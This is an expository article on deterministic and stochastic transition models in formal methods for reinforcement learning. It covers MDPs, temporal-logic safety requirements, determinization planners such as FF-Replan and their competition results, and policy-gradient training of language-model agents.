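# Deterministic and stochastic transitions in formal methods for reinforcement learning

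## How transitions and safety requirements are written down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does so. Researchers combine the two where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, the maker of a warehouse robot would want proof that the robot stays out of the area where people walk, which a high average score in testing can't provide.

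Any proof of this kind rests on a model of how the environment responds to actions. The simplest models are deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given situation has exactly one outcome. A planner can then work out a sequence of actions in advance and check it by following a single chain of events. Real environments are rarely deterministic. Wheels slip and networks drop messages, so the same action in the same situation can have different outcomes. Stochastic models allow for this by giving every action a probability distribution over outcomes. This changes what counts as a plan, and it means that "satisfying a safety requirement" can be defined in several ways.

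### States, actions and transitions

A state describes the situation at one moment in as much detail as the model needs, such as the position of a robot or the memory contents of a game console. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. A deterministic transition function T: S × A → S takes a state s and an action a and returns the single next state T(s, a). Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal, normally uses functions of this type. *WLPlan* (2024), which describes a planning tool, defines each action as a function from states to states, with a special value for states where the action is not available.

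Reinforcement learning more often starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions, and a function P, where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities sum to 1. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. The support of s and a is the set of next states with nonzero probability, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the MDP. Most versions also attach a reward or a cost to each step.

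Every deterministic model is an MDP of a special kind. Given T, define

P(s' | s, a) = 1 if s' = T(s, a), and 0 otherwise.

Each distribution then puts probability 1 on one state (a Dirac distribution), so its support has one member. Conversely, if every support in an MDP has exactly one member, that member is T(s, a) and the MDP is a deterministic model. A method that is correct for all MDPs is therefore correct for deterministic models, but the reverse need not hold.

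Some fields leave out probabilities. In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, the transition function returns a non-empty set of states that may occur after the action, as in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026). Planners usually describe such an action by a list of possible effects, and *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) counts an action as deterministic exactly when its list has one entry. Replacing each distribution in an MDP with its support produces a nondeterministic model. This loses information, because an outcome with probability one half and an outcome with probability one in a million are both recorded only as possible.

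Control engineers prefer a fourth notation, s' = f(s, a, w), where w is a random input such as a gust of wind. Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023), in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this form covers both cases, since setting w to zero gives a deterministic system. The probability that P assigns to s' is the total probability of all values of w that lead to s'. In a finite model, f can also be built from P by drawing w uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing that interval into one piece per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability.

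When states are continuous, set-based and probabilistic notations suit different purposes. Quer and Ribera Borrell work through the example of a particle whose next position is its present position, plus a drift that the controller can influence, plus Gaussian noise. P becomes a probability density. Gaussian noise can move the particle any distance, however improbably, so the set of possible next positions is the whole space for every action. A purely set-based description could not be used to distinguish between actions unless the modeller first bounded the noise.

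The ledge example, a small MDP, shows the notations side by side. From state Start, an agent can take the action "ledge" or "detour". Ledge has a cost of 1 and leads to Goal with probability 0.95 and to Pit with probability 0.05. Detour has a cost of 5 and always leads to Goal. Goal and Pit are final states, where the agent stays at no further cost, so Pit is a dead end. In set notation, ledge has the successors {Goal, Pit} and detour has {Goal}. With a random input w drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, f(Start, ledge, w) is Goal when w is below 0.95 and Pit otherwise, while f(Start, detour, w) is Goal for every w. A deterministic function T can describe detour exactly, but it can describe ledge only by dropping one of the two outcomes.

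### Sticky actions and other sources of randomness

Video games are a second example. The Arcade Learning Environment is a test platform that lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600. The console has no source of random numbers, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) added randomness through "sticky actions". At each time step, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with probability ς and repeats the last action it executed.

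Whether the next frame is predictable now depends on the previous action, so that action has to become part of the state. Let T be the game's own deterministic transition function, b the last executed action and a the agent's new choice. The pair (s, b) then moves

- to (T(s, a), a) with probability 1 − ς,
- to (T(s, b), b) with probability ς.

If a and b are the same action, the two lines merge and the step is deterministic. If the agent keeps selecting the same new action, the probability that the old one persists for exactly k further steps is ςᵏ(1 − ς). The article swaps ς and 1 − ς in this formula. At ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one step late about 19% of the time.

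The platform's default is now 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any lag. The Farama Foundation lists a repeat probability of 0.25 for the v0 and v5 environments but 0 for v4, so one published score on a game may come from a stochastic environment and another from a deterministic one.

Sticky actions affect only whether the agent's chosen action is executed. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark built on modified Atari games, sorts environments by their source of uncertainty.

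| Type | Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Atari game with its memory contents visible to the agent |
| 1 | The executed action may differ from the chosen one | A random joystick move replaces the agent's move |
| 2.1 | Random events unrelated to the action | In Breakout, a ball sometimes bounces off a block without destroying it |
| 2.2 | The rules change over time | After 300 steps the game switches to different dynamics |
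| 3.1 | The agent must infer the state from rich observations | The ordinary Atari screen image |
| 3.2 | Observations leave out part of the state | An invisible opponent in Boxing |

A single function P(s' | s, a) is enough for types 0, 1 and 2.1. For type 1 it is a weighted sum, Σ C(ã | a) P(s' | s, ã), where C(ã | a) is the probability that ã replaces the chosen action a. For type 2.1 it is an average over the random event. Type 2.2 needs a separate function Pₜ for each time t, or a clock inside the state. Types 3.1 and 3.2 concern what the agent can see. A fully deterministic game can look random to an agent that cannot tell two states apart. The benchmark uses the term "sticky actions" differently from Machado and colleagues, whose method repeats the previous action. The benchmark's formula mixes the chosen action with one drawn from a fixed distribution, and its software substitutes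 a random action.

The benchmark also gives some idea of how much randomness a learned model can miss. Barsainyan and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a model of the game and train inside it. In the game BankHeist, they added a 0.001 chance that the player's character jumps to another city. The variance of the actual states rose by about 300, while the variance that the two learned models predicted rose by less than 0.02. This was a single test with one repeated action.

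### Plans, policies and runs

A run is a sequence of alternating states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ … In a deterministic model, the initial state and a fixed list of actions, called an open-loop plan, determine the whole run, so one simulation is enough to check the plan. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) notes that under uncertainty, fixed decisions no longer induce a single path. The possible paths form a tree, with a branch for each possible outcome at each step. With two outcomes per step, 20 steps give more than a million runs.

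The agent therefore needs a policy, which specifies what to do on each branch. In general, a policy maps the history so far to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A policy can be deterministic or stochastic whether or not the transitions are deterministic. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its moves produces a branching tree even in a deterministic environment.

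The value of reacting to outcomes depends on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a worked example with two steps and a choice of up or down at each. Going down first earns 20 whatever follows. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. The second move must be up in one state and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. A fixed plan that starts with up is right half the time and earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. A policy that goes up, observes the resulting state and then picks the matching move earns 30 every time.

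The Atari experiments show the same effect in a messier setting. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, an algorithm that stores every history it has encountered and follows the best trajectory found so far, with occasional random moves. In the deterministic version of Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to respond to the screen. With ς = 0.25, the Brute fell to 308 and DQN only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN stayed just under 700. The Brute did not do well in every game (it scored about 1 in Freeway, where DQN scored 32), but where it did, it depended on repeating a sequence exactly.

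The probability of a run explains the collapse. Multiply, for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action by the probability that the action has the recorded outcome:

Pr(s₀ a₀ s₁ … sₙ) = π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | s₀ … sₙ₋₁) P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

If the initial state is random, its probability is another factor in the product, as in *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016). In a deterministic model, a fixed plan produces one run whose factors are all 1, so the product is 1. Under sticky actions with ς = 0.25, a plan that changes its move at each of ten time steps executes exactly as written with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

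Many requirements concern runs that never end. We can extend the formula to them by treating the probability of a finite run as the total probability of all infinite runs that begin with it. By standard probability theory, these values determine the probability of events such as "the agent eventually reaches Goal".

### Stating a requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for properties of a whole run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the usual way. Each state carries labels such as "pit" or "goal", and a formula describes the sequence of labels along a run. The language has two basic operators besides "not" and "and". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before it.

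Two common abbreviations are F φ, which means that φ holds eventually, and G φ, which means that φ always holds. "Always avoid the pit" is written G ¬pit, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually reach the goal" is written F goal. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal and avoid the pit only until then can write ¬pit U goal.

A run violates G ¬pit at the first step labelled pit, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Formulas whose every violation occurs at some finite step like this are called safety formulas, and an automaton can detect the prefixes that violate them. A finite sequence of labels is never enough to establish that a run violates F goal, because the sequence could still continue to the goal. Establishing this after finitely many steps requires knowledge of the model, for instance that the agent is in a dead end.

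### Four ways to satisfy a requirement

In a deterministic model, a fixed plan produces one run, which either satisfies a formula φ or does not. If the plan can produce several runs, the designer has to specify how many of them must satisfy φ, and there are four common ways to do this.

| Requirement | Condition | Information needed about transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Surely | Every possible run satisfies φ | Supports |
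| Almost surely | Pr(φ) = 1 | Supports, in a finite MDP |
| With a threshold | Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ν | Probabilities |
| On average | Expected total cost ≤ d | Probabilities and costs |

The four conditions are equivalent for the single run of a fixed plan if ν < 1, the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit d satisfies 0 ≤ d < 1. Work on deterministic models therefore seldom needs to distinguish them.

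Sure satisfaction does not depend on how likely an outcome is. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) computes it by deleting the probabilities and letting an opponent choose each random outcome. Almost-sure satisfaction is weaker. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. A sender who keeps retrying fails k times in a row with probability pᵏ, which shrinks to 0 as k grows, so delivery is almost sure. It is not sure, because a run in which every message is lost is still possible.

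For safety formulas in a finite MDP, "surely" and "almost surely" are equivalent. If some possible run reaches the pit, it does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and the policy does not avoid the pit almost surely. The distinction matters for goals that an agent can keep trying to reach.

In a finite MDP, neither sure nor almost-sure satisfaction depends on the exact size of the probabilities. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) points out that almost-sure satisfaction still differs from letting an adversary choose the outcomes. A random outcome that gets infinitely many chances occurs infinitely often with probability 1, whereas an adversary can withhold it forever. FOND planning has no probabilities, so planners often add this property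 as an explicit fairness assumption. Designers can also combine the two conditions by requiring a critical property surely and a performance target almost surely. Doyen and Guha note that a policy may need unlimited memory to meet such a combination, even in an MDP.

A threshold requirement sets a safety threshold ν, the largest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state, so the policy must satisfy G ¬bad with probability at least 1 − ν. Because ν applies to the whole run, small risks at each step accumulate. A policy with an independent 1% chance of failure at each step fails within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

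Safe reinforcement learning mostly sets safety limits on averages. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a limit on expected total cost as one of the field's most popular formulations. One reason is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms can trade one against the other. By contrast, a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to handle directly.

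A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of entering an unsafe state. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues prove, by adding up the probabilities for the separate steps, that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed this number. Keeping the expected number below ν therefore keeps the risk below ν. However, a low risk does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot that enters an unsafe area with probability 0.01 and then stays there for 50 steps has an expected number of 0.5. If only the first unsafe step has a cost, the expected cost equals the risk.

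Discounting makes later costs count for less, so a limit on discounted cost may not limit the probability of visiting an unsafe state. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a single visit to an unsafe state at step 300 contributes 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a policy certain to make that visit would still meet a limit of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error for a fixed time horizon and shows that it vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. A stricter constant in the cost function removes the error but makes the constraint more conservative.

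An average also doesn't determine how much outcomes vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies in a tiny model where each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage.

The best policy under a probability-one limit of 5 moves left five times and stops, so every episode does exactly 5 units of damage. Under an expected limit of c, the best policy moves left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, damage also averages 5 units, but one episode in six does no damage and about one in six does 10 units or more.

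*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit on expected cost does not bind every individual run. Its theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process. In the remaining cases, the algorithm may choose a policy that breaks the limit because the data were misleading. δ therefore measures how far to trust the claim that a learned policy meets its requirement. It is easy to confuse with the safety threshold ν, which measures how often a given policy fails when it runs.

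## The case for planning with a deterministic model and correcting course

If every action has one outcome, a planner can ignore the differences between sure, almost-sure and threshold requirements and look for one good run. The real environment may depart from the plan, but an agent that observes its state will notice and can plan again from there. People who work this way accept that their model is wrong, but argue that solving it in a fraction of a second, as often as necessary, can work better than using a correct model that no computer can solve in the time available.

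### What a single outcome saves

*Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty* (Schmalz, 2021) treats deterministic planning as finding a path through a graph. Each state is a point, and each action is an arrow to the next state, with its cost as the arrow's length. A plan is a path from the initial state to a goal. Since every action has a positive cost, the lowest-cost path never visits a state twice, so a search can drop any route that returns to a state it has already reached at lower cost. A search can't rely on this when outcomes are random, because a good policy may return to the same state many times, for example when a robot keeps dropping the block it is trying to lift.

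A plan is also much smaller than a policy. A plan of 50 actions passes through 51 states, but a policy needs an action for every state that chance may lead to, which in the worst case is a large share of all states. A problem described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. An agent that replans deals only with the surprises that happen. If each step has a 5% chance of a surprise, a 20-step plan has one on average, so the agent plans about twice when recoveries are short.

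*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard it is to find an optimal policy in deterministic and stochastic models. It covers three versions of the problem: a finite number of steps, an infinite run with discounted costs, and an infinite run judged by its average cost. Algorithms for the stochastic versions already ran in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The paper proves that all three stochastic versions are P-complete, so they are at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that dividing the work among many processors can't speed up such problems by much, whereas the deterministic versions can be solved very fast in parallel.

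Shortest paths suggest why. Suppose steps can differ in length, and a computer has found the shortest route of at most 8 steps between every pair of states. It can join two such routes at each possible midpoint and keep the shortest result, which gives the shortest routes of at most 16 steps. Separate processors can handle separate pairs. Starting from single steps, twenty doublings cover routes of about a million steps. With random outcomes there is no fixed midpoint, because the agent could be in any of several states halfway through, and the best second half depends on which one. The usual method instead works backwards from the end, one step at a time.

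The gap is wider when the number of steps is written in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a million. Doubling still takes polynomial time in a deterministic model. But computing an optimal policy for an MDP with a horizon written this way is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the input.

These results assume a model that lists its states one by one. Planners usually read a compact description instead, in which each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so even deterministic problems can be very hard. In practice, heuristics developed over decades help by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, which lets a search skip most of the graph. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) attribute their planner's success mainly to these heuristics.

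Deterministic transitions also make learning easier and exploration simpler, because one trial of an action in a state shows where it always leads. With stochastic transitions, an agent in the ledge example could try the ledge 20 times and still have a 36% chance of never falling. A deterministic model also has no probabilities to misestimate, so its designer doesn't have to decide whether the ledge fails 5% or 8% of the time.

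Finally, some environments really are deterministic. A sliding-tile puzzle is one, and so is an Atari game without sticky actions if the agent can read the console's memory. For these, the deterministic model involves no approximation.

### How FF-Replan works

FF-Replan is the best-known planner of this type. Yoon and colleagues built it around FF, a fast classical planner from 2001.

1. Before execution, determinize the problem by converting every probabilistic action into one or more deterministic actions.
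2. Run FF on the converted problem to get a list of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. Simulate this list with the deterministic actions, and store each state along the way with its planned action.
4. Execute the stored action for the current state in the real environment and observe the next state.
5. If the next state has a stored action, repeat step 4. If it does not, return to step 2 and plan from there. Stop at the goal.

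The stored pairs gradually form a partial policy, although no calculation of risk has gone into it.

Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of doing step 1. Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. All-outcomes determinization turns each outcome into a separate action, so FF plans as if the agent could choose the outcome. When FF picks one of these new actions, FF-Replan executes the original action it came from.

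In the ledge example, likeliest-outcome determinization makes the ledge always lead to Goal at a cost of 1. All-outcomes determinization splits the ledge into two actions, "ledge to Goal" and "ledge to Pit", each at a cost of 1. Both methods keep the detour at a cost of 5, so a planner that minimizes cost takes the ledge, and one run in twenty ends in Pit. Replanning can't help then because no action leads out of Pit.

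Whether the ledge is a bad choice depends on how bad Pit is. Schmalz describes a standard treatment of dead ends, which adds a "give up" action that ends the run with a fixed penalty D. The expected cost of the ledge is then 1 + 0.05D, so the detour is better once D exceeds 80. A safety requirement with a threshold ν below 0.05 rules out the ledge more directly. Neither deterministic model can be used to check this, because the conversion removed the 0.05 probability.

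The two methods choose different routes if the ledge leads to Goal with probability 0.4 and to Pit otherwise. Likeliest-outcome determinization sends the agent on the detour, because the ledge's likeliest outcome is now Pit, while all-outcomes determinization still sends it along the ledge. But if a slip only returns the agent to Start, the ledge is the right choice, because retrying until it works has an expected cost of 1/0.4 = 2.5, compared with 5 for the detour. All-outcomes determinization finds this solution, but likeliest-outcome determinization still takes the detour because in its model the ledge always leads back to Start.

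The one guarantee of all-outcomes determinization is that it finds a plan with a nonzero probability of reaching the goal whenever one exists (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019, *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*). In a finite model without dead ends, an agent that replans after every unexpected outcome therefore reaches the goal almost surely. If no plan is longer than L steps, each one runs exactly as written with probability at least p_min to the power L, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. After an unexpected outcome, the agent can always find another plan from its new state, so the probability of never reaching the goal is zero.

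The guarantee doesn't limit expected cost. If the ledge works with probability 0.1 and a slip leads back to Start, crossing it has an expected cost of 10, but a planner using all-outcomes determinization still chooses it over the detour. Pineda and Zilberstein warn that the expected cost of such plans can be arbitrarily higher than that of the best policy.

### The 2004 and 2006 competitions

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition took place in 2004. A server simulated the environment, and each planner had 15 minutes per problem to complete up to 30 trials. Most entrants used methods designed for MDPs, but the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan won. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same 20 problems.

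In 14 of these problems, the agent had to stack blocks or deliver boxes. A block might drop onto the table or a truck might arrive in the wrong city, but the agent could always recover. The all-outcomes version reached the goal in every trial of all 14 problems, and the most-likely-outcome version did so in 12. It failed on the other two, apparently because FF took too long. Both versions did much better than the entrants that had no hand-written advice or prior training.

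The two versions differed most on a travel problem called ztravel. Each journey ends with a "complete" action that has a very small chance of working, and the agent has to repeat it until it works. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so a determinization that keeps only the most likely outcome deletes every successful arrival and leaves a problem with no solution. This version failed all 30 trials, while the all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30.

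Both versions of FF-Replan did poorly on problems with dead ends. In the exploding-block problem, putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys whatever is underneath, and losing the table or a block needed for the goal makes the goal unreachable. A careful agent first sets each block down on unneeded ones until it has detonated. The likeliest-outcome version reached the goal in 3 of 30 trials and the all-outcomes version in 5. Every other entrant scored zero, including those that reasoned about probabilities, so the low scores reflect the problem's difficulty more than the effect of determinization. Better evidence about determinization comes from a driving problem with two routes, only one of which had spare tyres. A flat tyre without a spare was a dead end. Both versions succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while one other entrant succeeded in all 30.

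The 2006 competition had nine domains, each with 15 problems and 30 trials per problem. FF-Replan was not an official entry, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of successful trials and includes FPG, the official winner.

| Domain | Dead ends | All outcomes | Likeliest outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86 | 77 | 63 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 76 |
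| Random | No | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno (travel) | No | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | Yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82 | 69 | 75 |

Averaged over the nine domains, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 77% of trials and FPG in 54%. The all-outcomes version did well even in domains with dead ends, which seems to contradict the results from 2004. Yoon and colleagues found that the new exploding-block problems were much easier, because ignoring the explosions mattered less. Many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan succeeded by luck on some of the others. They concluded that the competitions had not tested the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and suggested that future organizers use a replanner to help find problems on which replanning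 fails.

Success rates also don't show that FF-Replan sometimes took many more actions than other planners. On Blocksworld, a planner called FOALP solved every trial with about 37 actions on average, against 73 for FF-Replan. In Pitchcatch, FF-Replan's successful trials took 588 actions on average and FPG's took 20, although FPG succeeded less than half as often.

### Dead ends and "probabilistically interesting" problems

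FF-Replan's results led some people to suggest that replanning might be all that probabilistic planning needs. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which a planner that determinizes loses information it needs. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes their criteria informally:

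- There is more than one path from the initial state to the goal.
- At some point where the paths divide, the agent's choice of action affects which path it is likely to follow.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. Somewhere on the way to the goal, two actions both leave some chance of success, and one carries a higher risk of the dead end.

The third criterion matters most. A probabilistic planner cannot improve on the result if every action that can reach the goal carries the same risk, and an all-outcomes planner would not choose a risky action that could never reach the goal.

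Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Likeliest-outcome determinization deletes the fall, and all-outcomes determinization lets the planner choose the safe landing. With either method, the planner climbs down and succeeds only 60% of the time, although calling for help would always have worked. The ledge example meets all three criteria for the same reasons.

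Little and Thiébaux also considered a conversion that keeps the probabilities. As before, it makes every outcome a separate action, but it sets each action's cost to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. Adding these costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost path is the single most probable one. In the ledge example, "ledge to Goal" has a cost of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and the detour has a cost of 0, so the planner takes the detour. This conversion also solves the roof problem.

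Planning for the single most probable path to the goal fails when success is spread over many paths. Suppose one action leads to ten different states with probability 0.1 each, all of which lead safely to the goal. Another action leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. The first action always succeeds, but each of its paths has a probability of only 0.1, so the planner picks the second action, which fails half the time.

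The criteria concern the probability of reaching the goal, so a problem without dead ends is not "interesting" by them. A replanner may still be far less efficient than it could be on such a problem, as in the version of the ledge example where taking the ledge succeeds one time in ten.

How often real problems meet the criteria is a separate question. Schmalz calls dead ends avoidable if some policy is certain to reach the goal, and unavoidable if none is. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, say that unavoidable dead ends are common, for instance where actions can fail or resources such as fuel are limited. The natural aim is then to maximize the probability of reaching the goal, but a deterministic model can't be used to compute that probability.

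### Keeping some of the uncertainty

Later researchers tried to keep the speed of deterministic planning while restoring some of the information it leaves out. The planner RFF extends its plan to cover likely deviations until the probability of reaching a state outside the plan falls below a set limit. Hindsight optimization samples several possible futures and plans for each.

Pineda and Zilberstein treat determinization as one extreme in a range of models. They divide the outcomes of each action into primary ones, which may occur any number of times, and exceptions, which the plan allows for at most k times. Each state in their model includes a counter j that starts at k. While j is above 0, the model uses the true probabilities, and each exception lowers j by 1. When j is 0, the model drops the exceptions and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Most-likely-outcome determinization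 is the case with one primary outcome per action and k = 0.

With k = 1, a planner for the ledge example includes the 5% chance of a fall in its model and can weigh it against taking the detour. One exception is not always enough. A driver with one spare tyre gets stuck only at the second flat, which a plan with k = 1 leaves out. The driver can replan after the first flat, but by then the route with more spares may be far behind. Raising k makes the plan safer but the model larger. Pineda and Zilberstein found that allowing exceptions and allowing more than one primary outcome could each improve on ordinary determinization. They also found that the most likely outcome isn't always the best one to keep.

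Schmalz uses deterministic planning without losing accuracy. The CoGNeRe algorithm repeatedly sets up a deterministic problem whose solution either improves the current policy or proves it optimal, and it reaches the optimal policy in finite time. A linear program containing the real probabilities determines how to combine the deterministic planner's solutions, so the algorithm uses determinism to compute the final policy without assuming that the world is deterministic.

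### Replanning in 2023 and after

The 2023 competition moved to problems with continuous quantities, such as heating a building or steering drones. Twenty-nine competitors registered, but only one, DiSProD, delivered a final entry that the organizers could score. DiSProD replans after every action but also tracks an approximate distribution over future states. It won 18 of the 40 problem instances. A baseline that fixed its whole sequence of actions in advance won 15, so reacting to surprises brought little benefit on many of these problems.

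*JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) reports a broader comparison on 155 problem instances from the 2011, 2014 and 2023 competitions. GurobiPlan determinizes by replacing each random quantity with its mean, so an event with probability 0.95 enters its equations as 0.95. JaxPlan samples random outcomes and improves its actions by gradient ascent. Both replan at every step. A score of 1 means the best result of any planner tested, and 0 means no better than acting randomly or doing nothing.

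On the 2023 problems, JaxPlan did best overall and beat DiSProD. On the older problems, which have only discrete states, PROST did best overall. PROST is a tree-search planner that takes probabilities into account and won in 2011 and 2014. The gaps were largest where avoidable dead ends matter. With five seconds per decision, PROST scored 0.96 on Navigation, a domain designed to defeat planners that keep only the most likely outcome, while GurobiPlan scored 0.37 and JaxPlan 0.74. On TriangleTireworld, PROST scored 0.99, GurobiPlan 0.36 and JaxPlan 0.16.

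Other planners beat PROST on some problems. GurobiPlan scored 0.79 to PROST's 0.38 on AcademicAdvising, where a student has to work through chains of prerequisite courses. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that reasoning backwards from the goal helps there. JaxPlan scored 0.97 to PROST's 0.64 on Wildfire.

JaxPlan's low scores show that sampling doesn't guarantee good handling of dead ends. Gimelfarb and colleagues think its samples may miss a chain of unlikely steps that leads to one. Replanning remains competitive on problems where agents can recover from mistakes, but the best replanning planners now account for actions having more than one possible outcome, though PROST uses a determinized model to make its first estimates of how good each action is.

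### Language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers who train such models by reinforcement learning often treat each token as an action. The state is the user's request plus all the tokens so far, and the transition function T(s, a) appends token a to state s. This transition is exactly deterministic, and all the randomness is in the policy, which draws each token from a distribution. Training software can return to any earlier point by copying the text, and there is no transition model to learn.

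An agent that books flights or repairs software works over several turns, with a user or tool replying between them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeeUPO* that appending these replies to the state makes the transition non-deterministic. Unlike a calculator, a customer or a search engine may answer the same question differently each time. Copying the text also no longer restores the situation, because the agent may have changed a database.

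An agent that reads each reply before it acts again is already correcting course, so the difficulty is mainly in training, where the developer has to work out which actions contributed to a good result. One approach trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward from each state. To avoid training a critic, many recent methods sample a group of attempts at the same request and score each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same score.

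Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and in one attempt a lucky search result raises its chance of success to 90%. If it then succeeds, the later actions should score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because success was already likely. Subtracting the group average instead gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The error is V(s_t) − V(s₀), the difference between the expected reward at that point and at the start. Hu and colleagues show that this error cancels out on average in a simple, undiscounted policy update. It does not cancel in the clipped updates that most of these methods use, which limit how far the policy can move at once.

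Deterministic transitions do not remove the error. When a model answers a single question, its early tokens can also raise or lower the chance of a good answer. The error disappears only if the developer treats the whole response as one action, so that the model makes a decision only in the starting state. The table shows where Hu and colleagues find a guarantee that training converges to the best policy.

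| Method | One action is | Guarantee for one turn | Guarantee for several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | A token | Yes, with a perfect critic | Yes, with a perfect critic |
| GRPO (2024) | A token | No | No |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline (2025) | A token | No | No |
| RLOO (2024) | A response | Yes, without discounting | No |
| GSPO (2025) | A response | Yes, after removing its variance scaling | No |
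| SeeUPO (2026) | A response | Not listed | Yes |

The two 2025 methods have no critic, so they take less compute to run. GSPO can have a guarantee for one turn because the environment doesn't reply between its decision and the reward. Neither method has a guarantee once the environment replies. PPO accounts for random replies through its critic, but a perfect critic is an idealization, and Hu and colleagues note that accurate estimates are especially hard to get over several turns.

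SeeUPO keeps the group scores, drops the critic and models the replies as real transitions. It treats each turn as a separate agent with one decision to make and updates the turns from last to first. It therefore trains each turn against later turns that have already improved, much as the standard method for MDPs works backwards from the final step. The drawback is that every turn needs a separate update, in sequence.

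Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two sets of tasks that require several rounds of tool use. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, it completed 60.8% of tasks on average over four attempts, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over the other methods. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, it completed 53.1%, a relative improvement of 24% to 42%. Unlike some of the other methods, SeeUPO did not collapse during training. The methods differ in several respects, so these figures don't isolate the effect of modelling the replies. In a separate test of the update order, which bears more directly on the theory, working from the last turn to the first gave the best results.

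## The case for treating every possible outcome as an opponent's choice

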